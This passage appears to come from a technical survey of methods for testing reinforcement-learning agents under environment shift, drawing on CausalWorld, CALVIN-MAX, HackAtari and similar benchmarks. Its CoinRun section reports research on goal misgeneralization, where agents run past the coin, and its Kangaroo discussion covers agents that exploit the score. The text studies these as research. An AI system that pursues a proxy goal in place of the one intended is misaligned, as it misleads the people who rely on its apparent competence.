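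A distance based on visited states depends partly on the policy, because the policy helps determine which states are visited. A policy that fails after a change visits states it never saw in training, while one that copes stays in familiar states. The same environment then looks far for the first policy and near for the second, so the distance partly measures the failure it should help to explain. Collecting the states with one fixed policy avoids this problem. *DRED* (2024) avoids it by comparing the levels of a grid game instead of the agent's path through them. It also tracks features of the levels, such as shortest path length to the goal and lava density.

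Comparing variables one at a time can miss a shift. In the linear task, for a policy that ignores the signal, reversing the signal changes how the values of $X$ and $Z$ pair up but leaves the distribution of each variable unchanged. When the pairs are compared using the root-mean-square version of the Wasserstein distance, reversing the signal gives a distance of 0.12 from training, and fixing it at 0 gives 0.14. This is the measure under which Caron and colleagues' near and far labels swap.

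With camera images, the tester has to choose whether to measure distance from the training environments in raw pixels or in some summary of them. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests agents against video backgrounds and plots their returns against the pixel distance from the training images. It also measures distance in the features that each agent's network computes. A smaller feature distance generally went with a higher return. But the paper's method trains the network to bring the features of different environments closer together, so the same test images can be nearer to the training images for that agent than for another. Feature distance is probably more useful for explaining a result than for setting up the test.

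### Loss of a reference agent

The last scale ranks environments by how much return some agent loses in them, which lets testers compare changes in gravity, friction and camera angle in the same unit. But the scale is circular if that agent is also the one being tested. A tester might label the five environments with the largest losses "far" and then report that the policy does worse in far environments. That result follows from the labels and would hold even if the losses were pure noise.

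Using a separate reference agent removes the circularity but makes the ranking depend on that agent's weaknesses. In *RL-ViGen*, for example, the hard camera change ranks as further from training than the hard color change when PIE-G is the reference, but the order is reversed with SGQN.

For these reasons, it is best to define distance before testing the policies, using a property of the environment such as a parameter or the states that a fixed policy visits. A reference agent's loss can then serve as a second description, but it shouldn't determine which tests count as far.

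### Holding out the extreme driving scenes

Researchers who work with recorded data can choose which recordings to leave out of training, although they can't rewrite an equation. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) hold out scenes in this way for programs that predict where vehicles and other road users will go next. One function describes each scene, for example by a number, and another uses the descriptions to choose which scenes to hold out. They used this method to split about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset into 70 percent for training, 15 percent for validation and 15 percent for testing.

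Navarro and colleagues built three tests this way. In the first, the function counts road users that have no influence on the car of interest, and the 15 percent of scenes with the most of them form the test set. They then deleted these background users from the test scenes, which should not change a good prediction. In the second, the function scores how relevant a scene is to the car's safety, and the top 15 percent again form the test set. For the third, they turned each road map into a graph, clustered the graphs and held out the most clearly separated clusters.

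They trained five predictors once on each split. The table gives the average percentage change from validation to test scenes. Position error is the distance from a path's actual end point to the closest of six predicted end points. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 meters of another road user's actual path.

| Test scenes | Position error | Collision rate |
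|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Most background road users, then deleted | +21.1 | −21.9 |
| Highest safety relevance | +10.9 | +25.6 |
| Most distinct road maps | +13.0 | −5.4 |

The random selection is a useful control because it shows that new scenes alone make little difference. The other rows rank differently depending on the measure. Deleting background users increased the position error the most but lowered the collision rate. The safety test had the smallest increase in position error of the three and the only increase in collisions. A tester who used only one measure could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which shift matters.

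The road-map test also shows that unusual scenes are not always difficult. The held-out maps were mostly long, straight corridors, simpler than the city streets in the training data. A basic predictor that uses no information about the map or other road users had a 4.6 percent lower position error on these maps than on the validation scenes, while the other four predictors had higher errors.

Choosing the top 15 percent makes the split easy to reproduce, but a percentile ranks scenes without measuring how much they differ. A scene just above the cutoff may be almost identical to one just below it, and the gap between training and test scenes depends on how far the dataset's tail extends. Selecting scenes by one property also selects for anything correlated with it. Navarro and colleagues checked one such correlate, the number of relevant road users, and found it was similar in the training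 and test scenes of the background test. That test still combines two changes, unusual scenes and deleted road users, so its result can't be attributed to the deletion alone.

These programs only predict movements. A bad prediction doesn't change the next scene, so errors can't build up as they do when a policy drives the car.

### Ranges A and B in CausalWorld

A simulator lets the tester set the properties directly. *CausalWorld*, the 2020 block-building environment by Ahmed and colleagues with the three-fingered robot, exposes variables such as gravity, friction, the masses and colors of objects, and the goal shape. A user chooses a training space and an evaluation space, each a set of permitted combinations of values. To make this easier, each variable has two ready-made ranges, called spaces A and B. The table lists some of these ranges in the simulator's units.

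| Variable | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | −10 to −7 | −7 to −4 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Block mass | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
| Block size, each side | 0.055 to 0.075 | 0.075 to 0.095 |
| Block's starting distance from the center | 0 to 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Block color, each channel | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

To test one variable, the user draws it from space B and all the others from space A. Drawing every variable from space B tests them all at once. The user can make the changes when an episode starts or while it is running.

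Ahmed and colleagues trained agents on four tasks: pushing a block, picking one up, carrying one over an obstacle, and stacking two. They used three algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) and three training curricula, with five random seeds for each combination, for a total of 180 agents. Curriculum 0 always starts from the same default task. For every episode, curriculum 1 draws a new goal position and orientation from space A, while curriculum 2 draws all the variables from that space.

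Each task had 12 test protocols. A protocol listed the variables to vary and the space to draw their values from, and every other variable kept its default value. Each agent attempted 200 episodes per protocol, and its score was the average final overlap with the goal.

In the pushing task, agents from curriculum 0 did well on the default task and when the block started in new positions from space A, but poorly with new goal positions from space A. Agents from curriculum 1 did well in all three cases. Agents from curriculum 2 never learned to push, even though some trained for 100 million steps. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that these agents may have needed more training. Another possibility is that no single strategy works for every combination of properties, since the agents couldn't observe all the properties that varied.

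For the curriculum 0 agents, the distance between visited states predicts the test results better than the parameter ranges do. These agents trained with one starting position and one goal, so both tests were outside their training parameter range, even though both used space A. The robot had pushed the block all over the floor while learning, as Ahmed and colleagues note, but it could not move the goal, so only the new goals took it outside the states it had visited.

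Spaces A and B are also farther apart for some variables than for others. The midpoint of the mass range more than doubles, from 0.03 to 0.0725, while the midpoint for gravity's strength falls by about a third, from 8.5 to 5.5. If an agent copes with new gravity but not with new masses, the smaller change in gravity could be the reason.

Changing several variables can even bring the task closer to training. In a simple model, the friction force on a sliding block is the product of the friction coefficient, the mass and the strength of gravity. Over space A, this force ranges from 0.03 to 0.27. A floor friction of 0.65, a mass of 0.05 and a gravity of −5 all lie in space B, but they give a force of 0.16, well inside the training range. The task still differs from training because the heavier block responds more slowly to a push, but counting the variables outside their training ranges would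 overstate the difference.

The protocols vary quantities but don't reverse relationships. For example, weaker gravity still points down and stronger friction still resists motion. None resembles Caron and colleagues' reversed signal, so a policy could pass all 12 and still fail such a test. The failures come from agents that Ahmed and colleagues trained in 2020, so they aren't evidence about what later methods can do.

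### Changes that arrive in mid-motion

Most of these tests alter the environment before the agent's first action. In a real kitchen or factory, though, someone may bump the camera while the robot is reaching for something. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) separates the drop in performance caused by a changed scene from the effect of the change happening partway through a task.

The test builds on CALVIN, a simulator in which a robot arm carries out five instructions in a row, such as turning off a light or stacking a block. Each case introduces one change during one of the instructions and compares three runs, which share every action up to the start of that instruction:

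- *Base* continues without the change.
- *Pre* has the change in place when the instruction begins.
- *Mid* receives the same change while the robot is moving, usually when the gripper first comes within 6 cm of the object.

If $Y^B$, $Y^P$ and $Y^M$ are the success rates of the three runs on the affected instruction, the total effect splits into two parts:

$$Y^M - Y^B = (Y^P - Y^B) + (Y^M - Y^P).$$

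The first bracket is the loss caused by the changed scene, and the second is the effect of timing. The full benchmark has 7,828 cases. Pakdamansavoji formed and finalized hypotheses using a small subset, then ran each of ten existing robot policies on 1,526 other cases.

Averaged over the policies, the success rate for the eight main changes was 69.9 percent in Base, 60.5 percent in Pre and 63.0 percent in Mid. Every policy did worse with the change than without it, by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points in Mid. These averages include cases in which the change never took place, for instance because the robot had already failed an earlier instruction, and those cases keep their Base result. Depending on the policy, the change took place in only 45 to 81 percent of cases, so its effect where it occurred was larger than the difference in the averages.

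Changes to the robot's visual input, such as camera shifts, sensor noise and new lighting, reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they arrived in mid-motion (95 percent interval 4.3 to 6.4). For physical changes, such as a moved block or a push on the arm, the estimated effect of timing was −0.6 points (interval −2.2 to 0.9).

A late change of view probably does less harm because a robot already close to the object has less left to do with a bad view. To check this, Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but kept the changed view. All ten policies then did worse than in Mid, by 3.0 to 20.4 points. Part of this loss comes from the rewound robot having fewer steps left, but every policy lost the benefit of a late change.

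The change also hurt performance on the next instruction, an effect that a test ending at the first success would miss. When a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next one with the change still in place.

Blocks move by 6 or 12 cm, and the arm by 5 or 10 cm. Pakdamansavoji chose the camera rotations by how far they displace the image, which is 10 to 20 pixels for the smaller version. The angle alone would mean little because the camera is about 4 meters from the table and has a narrow field of view. Pixel displacement measures the effect on the policy's input rather than on its success, so the scale isn't circular.

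### Saving and branching a simulation

CALVIN-MAX replays every run from the beginning, because restoring a saved state in CALVIN can shift positions by up to 1 cm. CALVIN's observations omit some of the simulator's state, including object velocities. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduces Interphyre, which can save the complete state of a two-dimensional physics simulation and run several versions from that point. If nothing is altered, a restored run is bit-for-bit identical to the original.

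A complete saved state must include how long each contact has lasted, as well as positions and speeds, because many Interphyre levels count as solved only after two objects have touched for a certain time. With a learned policy, the tester must also save the policy's memory and any actions it has planned but not yet carried out, as Pakdamansavoji does.

In Interphyre, the agent places a red ball, and the simulator then tests whether the ball sets off the required chain of events. In the catapult level, the red ball falls on one end of an arm and throws a green ball towards a basket. Chandra and colleagues took two versions of this level (8 and 5), each with a red-ball placement that worked. They saved the simulation when the red ball hit the arm, ran it for 30 more steps until the green ball was in the air, and then tried two alterations.

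| Version | No alteration | Black ball removed | Red ball shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Success | Failure | Success |
| 5 | Success | Success | Failure |

In version 8, the green ball bounces off the black ball into the basket, so removing the black ball makes the throw miss. In version 5, the green ball flies straight in. Averaging over the two versions would give each alteration a success rate of 50 percent and hide that the alterations matter in different situations. An edit's nominal size may therefore have little to do with its effect in a given scene.

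The tester can tie the branch to an event, such as a collision, instead of a step number. This matters when comparing scenes, because step 100 may come before the collision in one scene and after it in another.

Interphyre also keeps the physics separate from the layout. When Chandra and colleagues tried the same placement in version 8, the green ball flew just past the basket with weaker gravity, fell short without friction, and went too far with bouncier collisions. A search had found this placement for normal physics, so the failures show that the right action changes with the physics, but they don't test whether a learned policy would adjust.

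### Building a test and checking it

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a block-pushing policy trained with floor friction between 0.3 and 0.6 works on rougher floors. The procedure has seven steps, most of which check the environment without using the policy's score.

1. Edit one equation. Here the tester replaces the floor friction and leaves the mass, the camera and the goal alone. Combined edits need the design in "Comparing the two kinds of shift in one experiment".

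2. Confirm that the edit took effect. Simulators sometimes ignore a setting or overwrite it at the next reset. The tester can slide a block across both floors at the same speed and measure where it stops. *PhysCodeGym* (2026), a benchmark for programs that reconstruct physical scenes, requires such a check before anyone interprets the response, along with control scenes to check the measurement. In one of its examples, a ball hits a target, and the test removes the contact between them while keeping the ball's approach the same. The target should then no longer move in response to the ball.

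3. Confirm that the other equations are unchanged. Start both versions from the same state with the same actions and random numbers. Anything that doesn't depend on friction should match exactly. For variables that do, give their equations identical inputs in both versions and compare the outputs. It also helps to run the whole procedure without making any edit. Pakdamansavoji did this 293 times, and 283 runs reproduced the original exactly. The other ten differed because the code that applies a change also recalculates collisions. When Pakdamansavoji repeated them without that recalculation, they matched too.

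4. Look for physically impossible states. A larger block may start partly inside the floor, and the simulator may then throw it into the air. *CausalWorld* prevents this by setting the lowest starting height of a block's center to half the block's height. CALVIN-MAX rejects a change that moves or adds an object if it creates a new contact with the robot, or if any object not in the gripper moves by 5 mm or more while the robot holds still for 20 steps.

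5. Check the scoring rule. CALVIN judges an instruction by comparing the scene with how it looked when the instruction began. If the tester moves a block by 6 cm, the simulator may register a successful push by the robot. Pakdamansavoji therefore updates the stored position of the moved object.

6. Confirm that the task can still be solved. Interphyre comes with 25 levels and 10,000 versions of each, and for every version an exhaustive search over a grid of placements has found at least one that works. A solution under normal physics doesn't guarantee one under altered physics, so the tester has to repeat the search after the edit. Where a search is impractical, people can judge a sample. Pakdamansavoji looked at 400 altered scenes without seeing the results and judged 398 feasible and two unclear. That audit had a single judge and covered scenes from only one policy's runs.

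7. Vary the size in steps. The tester might use friction values of 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, and fix them before running the policy. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does something similar in a grid of connected rooms, with a numbered series of layouts that differ more and more from the one used in training. A series can reveal a sudden collapse like the one in the linear task.

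Discarding cases that fail the checks can bias a comparison. In CALVIN-MAX, 20.3 percent of the physical cases were impossible to carry out, mostly because there was no valid way to move the target or place an obstacle, compared with 0.5 percent of the perceptual cases. The remaining physical cases come from scenes with enough free space, which may also be easier for the robot. The same bias can arise between near and far tests, since a crowded table may have room to move a block by 6 cm but not by 12. A fair comparison of shift sizes should use only the scenes in which every size passes the checks, and report how many scenes this leaves out.

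## Separating a worse policy from a harder task

Regret distinguishes a worse policy from a harder environment, but to calculate it, testers need to know the best policy's return in the new environment. They rarely know this outside examples as small as the linear task, so in practice they compare the policy's score with other scores they can measure.

### Comparison scores and normalized loss

The most common comparison is with the same policy's return in its training environment. This shows how far the return has fallen, but not why. A random policy's return shows how much return is available in the new environment without skill. A reference policy trained in the shifted environment, ideally with the same algorithm and the same amount of experience, shows how much return a learner can get there. People can also provide a reference score if they can play the task.

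Let $G$ be the tested policy's return in the shifted environment, and let $G_{\text{ref}}$ and $G_{\text{rand}}$ be the returns of the reference policy and a random policy in that same environment. The *normalized loss* is

$$L = \frac{G_{\text{ref}} - G}{G_{\text{ref}} - G_{\text{rand}}}.$$

The ratio is 0 for a policy that matches the reference and 1 for a policy that does no better than chance. The numerator probably underestimates regret, since the reference policy may also be worse than the best policy.

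Suppose a policy's return drops from 80 to 50, and a random policy scores 10 in the shifted environment. If a reference policy trained for the new conditions scores 55 there, the normalized loss is 5/45, or 0.11, and most of the drop comes from the harder task. If the reference policy scores 90, the normalized loss is 40/80, or 0.5. The shifted task then allows at least as high a return as the original did, and the policy is 40 points short of what a learner can achieve there, which is more than the 30-point drop.

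The normalized loss also depends on the random policy's score. If a random policy scored 45 in the first case, the loss would be 5/10, the same as in the second case, even though the policy is only 5 points behind the reference. The gap in points is therefore worth reporting too. When the reference barely beats a random policy, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result means very little.

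### Reference policies on altered Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games, is one of the most widely used benchmarks in reinforcement learning. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) introduced altered versions of these games in *HackAtari*. They trained some PPO agents on the original games and others on the altered versions, then tested both groups on the altered versions. The table shows average scores for seven of their nine variations. The last column applies the formula above to those averages.

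| Game and change | Original game | Altered game, no retraining | Altered game, trained there | Altered game, random | Normalized loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 | 0.86 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2312 | 456 | 2228 | 135 | 0.85 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 | 0.80 |
| Frostbite, ice floes stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 59 | 0.78 |
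| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1181 | 109 | 0.64 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1838 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Frostbite is a real example of a small drop in score that can make a policy look better than it is. The player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, and the agent's score fell by only 15 percent when the floes stopped moving. But an agent trained on the still floes scored almost four times as much, so the first agent missed most of the points that had become available. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents trained in the new maze did about as well there as agents trained in the old maze did in the old one. The two mazes are therefore about equally hard to learn, and nearly all of the drop is due to the policy.

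Kangaroo shows how a reference policy can fail. The player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to her child while monkeys attack her. With the monkeys removed, the agent trained on the altered game scored 0, as did the random policy and the agent trained on the original game. Points were available, since people averaged 12,200 on the altered game. But an agent that starts with random actions rarely reaches the child, and without monkeys to punch it gets no reward along the way, so it has nothing to learn from. When Delfosse and colleagues also let the kangaroo start on a random floor, PPO agents did learn to reach the child. Training with these easier starts could therefore produce a better reference policy.

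The reference doesn't have to come from training in the shifted environment, since any policy that scores well there shows that the score is possible. The larger study that followed, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), includes a variation that turns Asterix, the hero of a collecting game, into Obelix. PPO's score fell from 8,588 to 5,594, while the random score rose from 219 to 2,063. An agent trained with another algorithm, IMPALA, went from 3,543 to 240,218 without retraining. With IMPALA as the reference, PPO's normalized loss is 0.99, compared with a 35% drop in its raw score.

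### Editing a game's memory

Earlier tests had mostly made games harder, so a drop in score could reflect the added difficulty rather than a flaw in the policy. To avoid this ambiguity, Blüml and colleagues made games easier. They call a variation a simplification if people at least maintain their performance on it. If a policy fails on a simplification, they argue, it must have learned the wrong thing.

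The games' source code isn't public, so the researchers edit the console's memory while a game runs. They first work out which memory cell holds which quantity, such as a car's color or a paddle's height, and then overwrite that cell. By 2025 the collection had more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The game's built-in opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The paddle's vertical position is therefore closely correlated with the ball's, and an agent can learn to locate the ball from the opponent's paddle. Maps of which pixels influence the agent's choices don't reveal this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that plays properly.

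The "lazy enemy" variation breaks the correlation. When the memory cell for the ball's horizontal speed shows that the ball is heading towards the agent, the edit overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value. If $E_t$ is the opponent's height and $Y_t$ the ball's, the change is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{before:} \quad E_{t+1} &\leftarrow g(E_t, Y_t) \\
\text{after:} \quad E_{t+1} &\leftarrow
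\begin{cases}
E_t & \text{if the ball is moving towards the agent} \\
g(E_t, Y_t) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
\end{aligned}
$$

This is a mechanism change. The opponent's height still depends on the ball's height when the ball moves away from the agent, but it now also depends directly on the ball's direction. When the ball approaches the agent, the opponent stays at its last height, so its position stops tracking the ball just when the agent most needs to know where the ball is. The ball follows the same rules as before, so a policy that watches the ball should perform as well as it did before the change.

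The table gives scores from the 2025 study. A score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of DQN, and the "masked" agent is a PPO agent that sees the moving objects with the background removed.

| Player | Original Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| PPO, masked | 18 | 12 |
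| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's score fell slightly at most, and the intervals around its two scores overlap. The masked agent used the same learning algorithm as the ordinary PPO agent and still won comfortably, so training on Pong doesn't always produce a policy that depends on the opponent's movement.

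### Seventeen games, and people on fifteen

Blüml and colleagues tested these agents on 17 games with one to four variations each. Most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game. The researchers ran 30 episodes per version and reported the average of the middle half of the scores, which limits the influence of a few lucky episodes. Every type of agent lost performance over the full set of variations.

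For 15 of the games, they also recruited people online to play the original and one variation. Each person practiced the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. To compare people with agents, the study subtracts the random score from each score and calculates the relative change:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|},$$

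where $M$ is the player's score, $R$ is the random score, and "old" and "new" are the original game and the variation.

Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, sharply on 11 of them. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the other agents that learn from raw images did worse. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees that take object properties such as position as input, were the most robust agents. They lost less than 30 percent of their performance on 9 games.

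The paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, which leaves the 134 unexplained. The number of variations on the 17 games is 30 in the text but 32 in a figure caption and in the appendix. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main result.

The drop in human scores on Ms. Pac-Man, from an average of 997 to 674 in the new maze, matters more. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people were tired, or that they had settled on a safe route that no longer worked. The second explanation is the same kind of narrow learning that the researchers attribute to the agents. They also count this variation as a simplification, although it doesn't meet their own definition of one. The agents still lost a larger share of their score, with PPO falling from 7,225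 to 357. The earlier reference policy is better evidence here than the human scores, because it shows that a learner can do as well in a new maze as in the old one.

Later work from an overlapping group of researchers suggests that the agent's input strongly affects how much its score drops. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a list of objects instead of an image. One agent received each object's position on the screen, and another with the same network received each position relative to the player's character. On HackAtari variations of 13 games, the first agent lost 30 percent of its score and the second lost 4 percent. So large losses on these variations aren't inevitable for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Both figures compare an agent with its own score on the original game, so they could understate the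 loss on variations where more points are available.

### People as a reference

The relative change favors players who start with low scores. In Pong, people went from 5.4 points above the random score to 8.4 above it, a 55 percent increase, but still lost badly in both versions. PPO's change was −85 percent, yet it ended only 3 points below them. In Space Invaders, when the shields were moved three pixels to the side, PPO's score fell and people's rose, but PPO still scored 1,158 to their 287. Blüml and colleagues point out that their measure compares each player only with itself.

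The choice of human reference also affects the score. Many Atari papers report a *human-normalized score*, which is 0 percent for random play and 100 percent for a human reference. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that an agent called LBC averages over 11,000 percent when the reference is a person with two hours of practice, but about 77 percent when the reference is human world records. Normalized loss also depends on the reference. For PPO in the altered Pong of the 2025 study, the loss is 0.33 relative to the study's participants and 0.86 relative to the 2024 agent trained on the variation.

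People also have several advantages besides what they learned from the original game. They know what a road is and that it's easier to cross when the cars have stopped. The study's instructions gave them the goal and scoring rules, and the sample page for Freeway in the appendix mentions that all cars are stopped in the variation. The agents had to infer everything from images and rewards. People always played the variation last, so part of their improvement may be due to practice. They could also keep learning during those 15 minutes. Most agents saw only the last four frames, and their policies were fixed, so some of the difference between people and agents comes from comparing a learner with a fixed policy.

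The agents' failures are still real. An agent that crosses a busy road about 30 times but hardly crosses it at all when the traffic stops has learned something very narrow, though we can't tell from its score what that is. It might, for example, time its steps by the movement of one particular car, or it might have learned a response to each familiar traffic pattern and have none for a line of stopped cars.

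In some variations the best policy changes as well. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys in Kangaroo earns 4.5 times as many points as reaching the child, so an agent that punches monkeys has learned what the score rewards, even if the game's manual describes a different goal. With the monkeys gone, that behavior earns nothing. The same is probably true of Seaquest, a submarine game in which agents earn most of their points by shooting. When the researchers removed the enemies, PPO's score fell from 1,836 to 0, while people's rose from 2,626 to 12,192. The zero shows that PPO had not learned to rescue divers, the other way to score, but it is weak evidence of a shortcut because shooting was a legitimate way to earn points in training.

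In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) reprogrammed Atari games from scratch so that changes no longer require memory edits. They again found that PPO agents mostly perform worse on altered versions of 15 games. They warn that some changes alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, and recommend reporting results for each type of change separately.

A change of color avoids most of these problems. In Boxing, coloring the agent's boxer red doesn't affect what the boxer should do or how many points are available, so the agent's original score is a fair reference and nobody needs to train a second policy. PPO's score fell from 99 to −1, about the same as random play, which is a normalized loss of about 1. The masked PPO agent's score fell only from 94 to 80. These results are much stronger evidence that the ordinary agent relied on color than the Kangaroo result is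 for any particular shortcut.

### An agent that runs past the coin

An older experiment shows why testers should record what an agent does as well as its score. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin in a level full of obstacles and enemies. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, but at a random position in the test. Randomizing the coin's position removes its dependence on where the level ends, so this is a hard intervention.

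The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped over the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent remains competent but appears to pursue something other than the reward. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent that falls into a pit before reaching the coin and one that runs past it both score 0. A tester who saw only the scores couldn't tell these failures apart, and might train the second agent to jump better, which wouldn't help it.

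The score can also make an agent look better than it is. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent because the coin often lies on the way to the end. With the baseline in place of the random policy and a perfect score as the reference, the normalized loss is 0.92. The trained agent's remaining advantage could come from avoiding obstacles better. It didn't seek out the coin and kept going after passing it. Langosco and colleagues had made a similar correction by measuring how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. For a task like this, a competent agent that ignores the goal is a more informative baseline than one that acts at random.

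The agent might have run to the right-hand end because it had learned to move right, or because it had learned to go to the wall that the coin used to be beside. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. An agent that sought the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The agent's critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so the critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin.

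They also propose a formal way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent is pursuing some goal with the probability of that path if the agent is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where it is more realistic to record deaths, final positions and missed coins.

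The agents' behavior depended heavily on the training levels. Placing the coin at a random spot in just 2 percent of them made the agents go for it much more often. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to find it anywhere. These results are for agents from 2021 and 2022 and don't show that later agents would run past the coin.

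A test like the permeable wall would also strengthen the Pong result. Agents may fail against a motionless opponent because they follow its paddle, or because they rarely saw the ball and that paddle so far apart in training. A tester could keep the ball's path fixed, place the opponent's paddle at several heights, and record where the agent moves its own. If the agent moves its paddle higher when the opponent's is placed higher, it is using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. If the agent's movements are erratic and unrelated to the height of the opponent's paddle, unfamiliar images are the more likely cause of the failure.

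## Comparing the two kinds of shift in one experiment

Caron and colleagues changed the kind of shift and its size together. To separate the two, a tester needs to run the same policies under both hard interventions and mechanism changes at each of several distances. The experiment also needs a control for lost information, and enough separately trained policies to show whether a difference comes from the algorithm or from a single training run.

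### Crossing kind with distance

For each distance, the tester builds one hard intervention and one mechanism change on the same variable. In the linear version of the task, the policy acts on a position $X$ and a signal $Z$, and $b$ is the weight it gives the signal. A convenient pair of tests is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hard intervention:} \quad Z_t &\leftarrow c + \eta_t \\
\text{mechanism change:} \quad Z_t &\leftarrow X_t + c + \varepsilon_{Z,t}
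\end{aligned}
$$

where $\eta_t$ is random noise with the same spread as the signal has in training. Both changes displace the signal by $c$, but the signal keeps following $X$ only under the mechanism change. They are also almost equally far from training on the Wasserstein scale from "Constructing near and far test environments". At $c = 0.2$ the distances are 0.21 and 0.20, and at $c = 0.8$ both are 0.80.

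| Displacement $c$ | Hard, $b = 0.4$ | Mechanism, $b = 0.4$ | Hard, $b = 0.6$ | Mechanism, $b = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.68 | 19.77 (training) | 19.42 | 19.73 (training) |
| 0.2 | 19.32 | 19.64 | 17.62 | 19.44 |
| 0.4 | 18.26 | 19.26 | about 12 | 18.58 |
| 0.8 | 13.99 | 17.72 | about 1 | 15.12 |

The effect of the kind of shift depends on the shift's distance. For the policy with $b = 0.4$, the gap between the two kinds grows from 0.09 at no displacement to 3.73 at a displacement of 0.8, because a displaced signal that still follows $X$ helps the policy correct the error caused by the displacement, while a signal cut off from $X$ doesn't.

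Hard interventions do more damage than adding a constant at every distance in this grid, which is the opposite of the order in Caron and colleagues' results. But adding a constant is only one of many mechanism changes. Another is completely reversing the signal, which is 0.12 from training on the same scale. At that distance, the policy with $b = 0.6$ earns 19.6 when the tester adds a constant, 18.9 when the tester replaces the signal with displaced noise, and about 0.1 when the tester reverses the signal. Neither kind of shift seems likely to be worse for every family of mechanism change, so a grid should include at least two families, such as displacements and changes of slope, and report them separately.

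Testing at several distances is worth the effort because a single distance can mislead. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) specified series of magnitudes in advance for tests of learned controllers. For one controller, a job scheduler called Decima, the result under delayed observations depended on the length of the delay, and the paper withdrew its claim that the result held across magnitudes.

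### Repeating the grid on a variable that matters

A policy that ignores $Z$ earns 19.80 in every cell of the grid, but every policy would also keep its training return if the edits had silently failed. Repeating the grid on a variable that the task depends on shows that the tests can detect a drop in return. It also prevents a policy from looking robust only because it ignores the one variable the tester changed.

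In the linear task, the tester can alter the policy's reading of $X$ without changing the true position. If the reading sticks at 0, the action is $-bZ_t$ and the feedback factor, the share of the error that carries over to the next step, is $1 - b$. The policy with $b = 0.4$ earns 19.64 and the one with $b = 0.6$ earns 19.68. The policy with $b = 0$, which passed every test of the signal, stops acting and earns about 13.

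The best possible policy for a stuck position reading also earns 19.68. The policy with $b = 0.6$ therefore has almost no regret, while the policy with $b = 0$ has a regret of more than 6. When the position reading is reversed, the policy with $b = 0.6$ still earns 19.24 and the other two fail, which is roughly the opposite of what happens when the signal is reversed. Unlike the changes to $Z$, these edits change the best policy, so each cell needs its own reference policy.

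### A matched control for lost information

Reversing a signal removes correct information and supplies misleading information. To separate the two effects, the tester can draw $Z$ at random from its training distribution, which removes the correct information without systematically misleading the policy.

In training, $X$ has a variance of $0.01(1+b^2)$, and the sensor noise adds another 0.01, so $Z$ has a variance of $0.01(2+b^2)$. When $Z$ is a random draw with that variance, the feedback factor is $b$. The new noise entering $X$ at each step has a variance of

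$$0.01 + b^2 \times 0.01(2+b^2) = 0.01(1+b^2)^2.$$

The long-run average of $X^2$ is therefore

$$\frac{0.01(1+b^2)^2}{1-b^2}.$$
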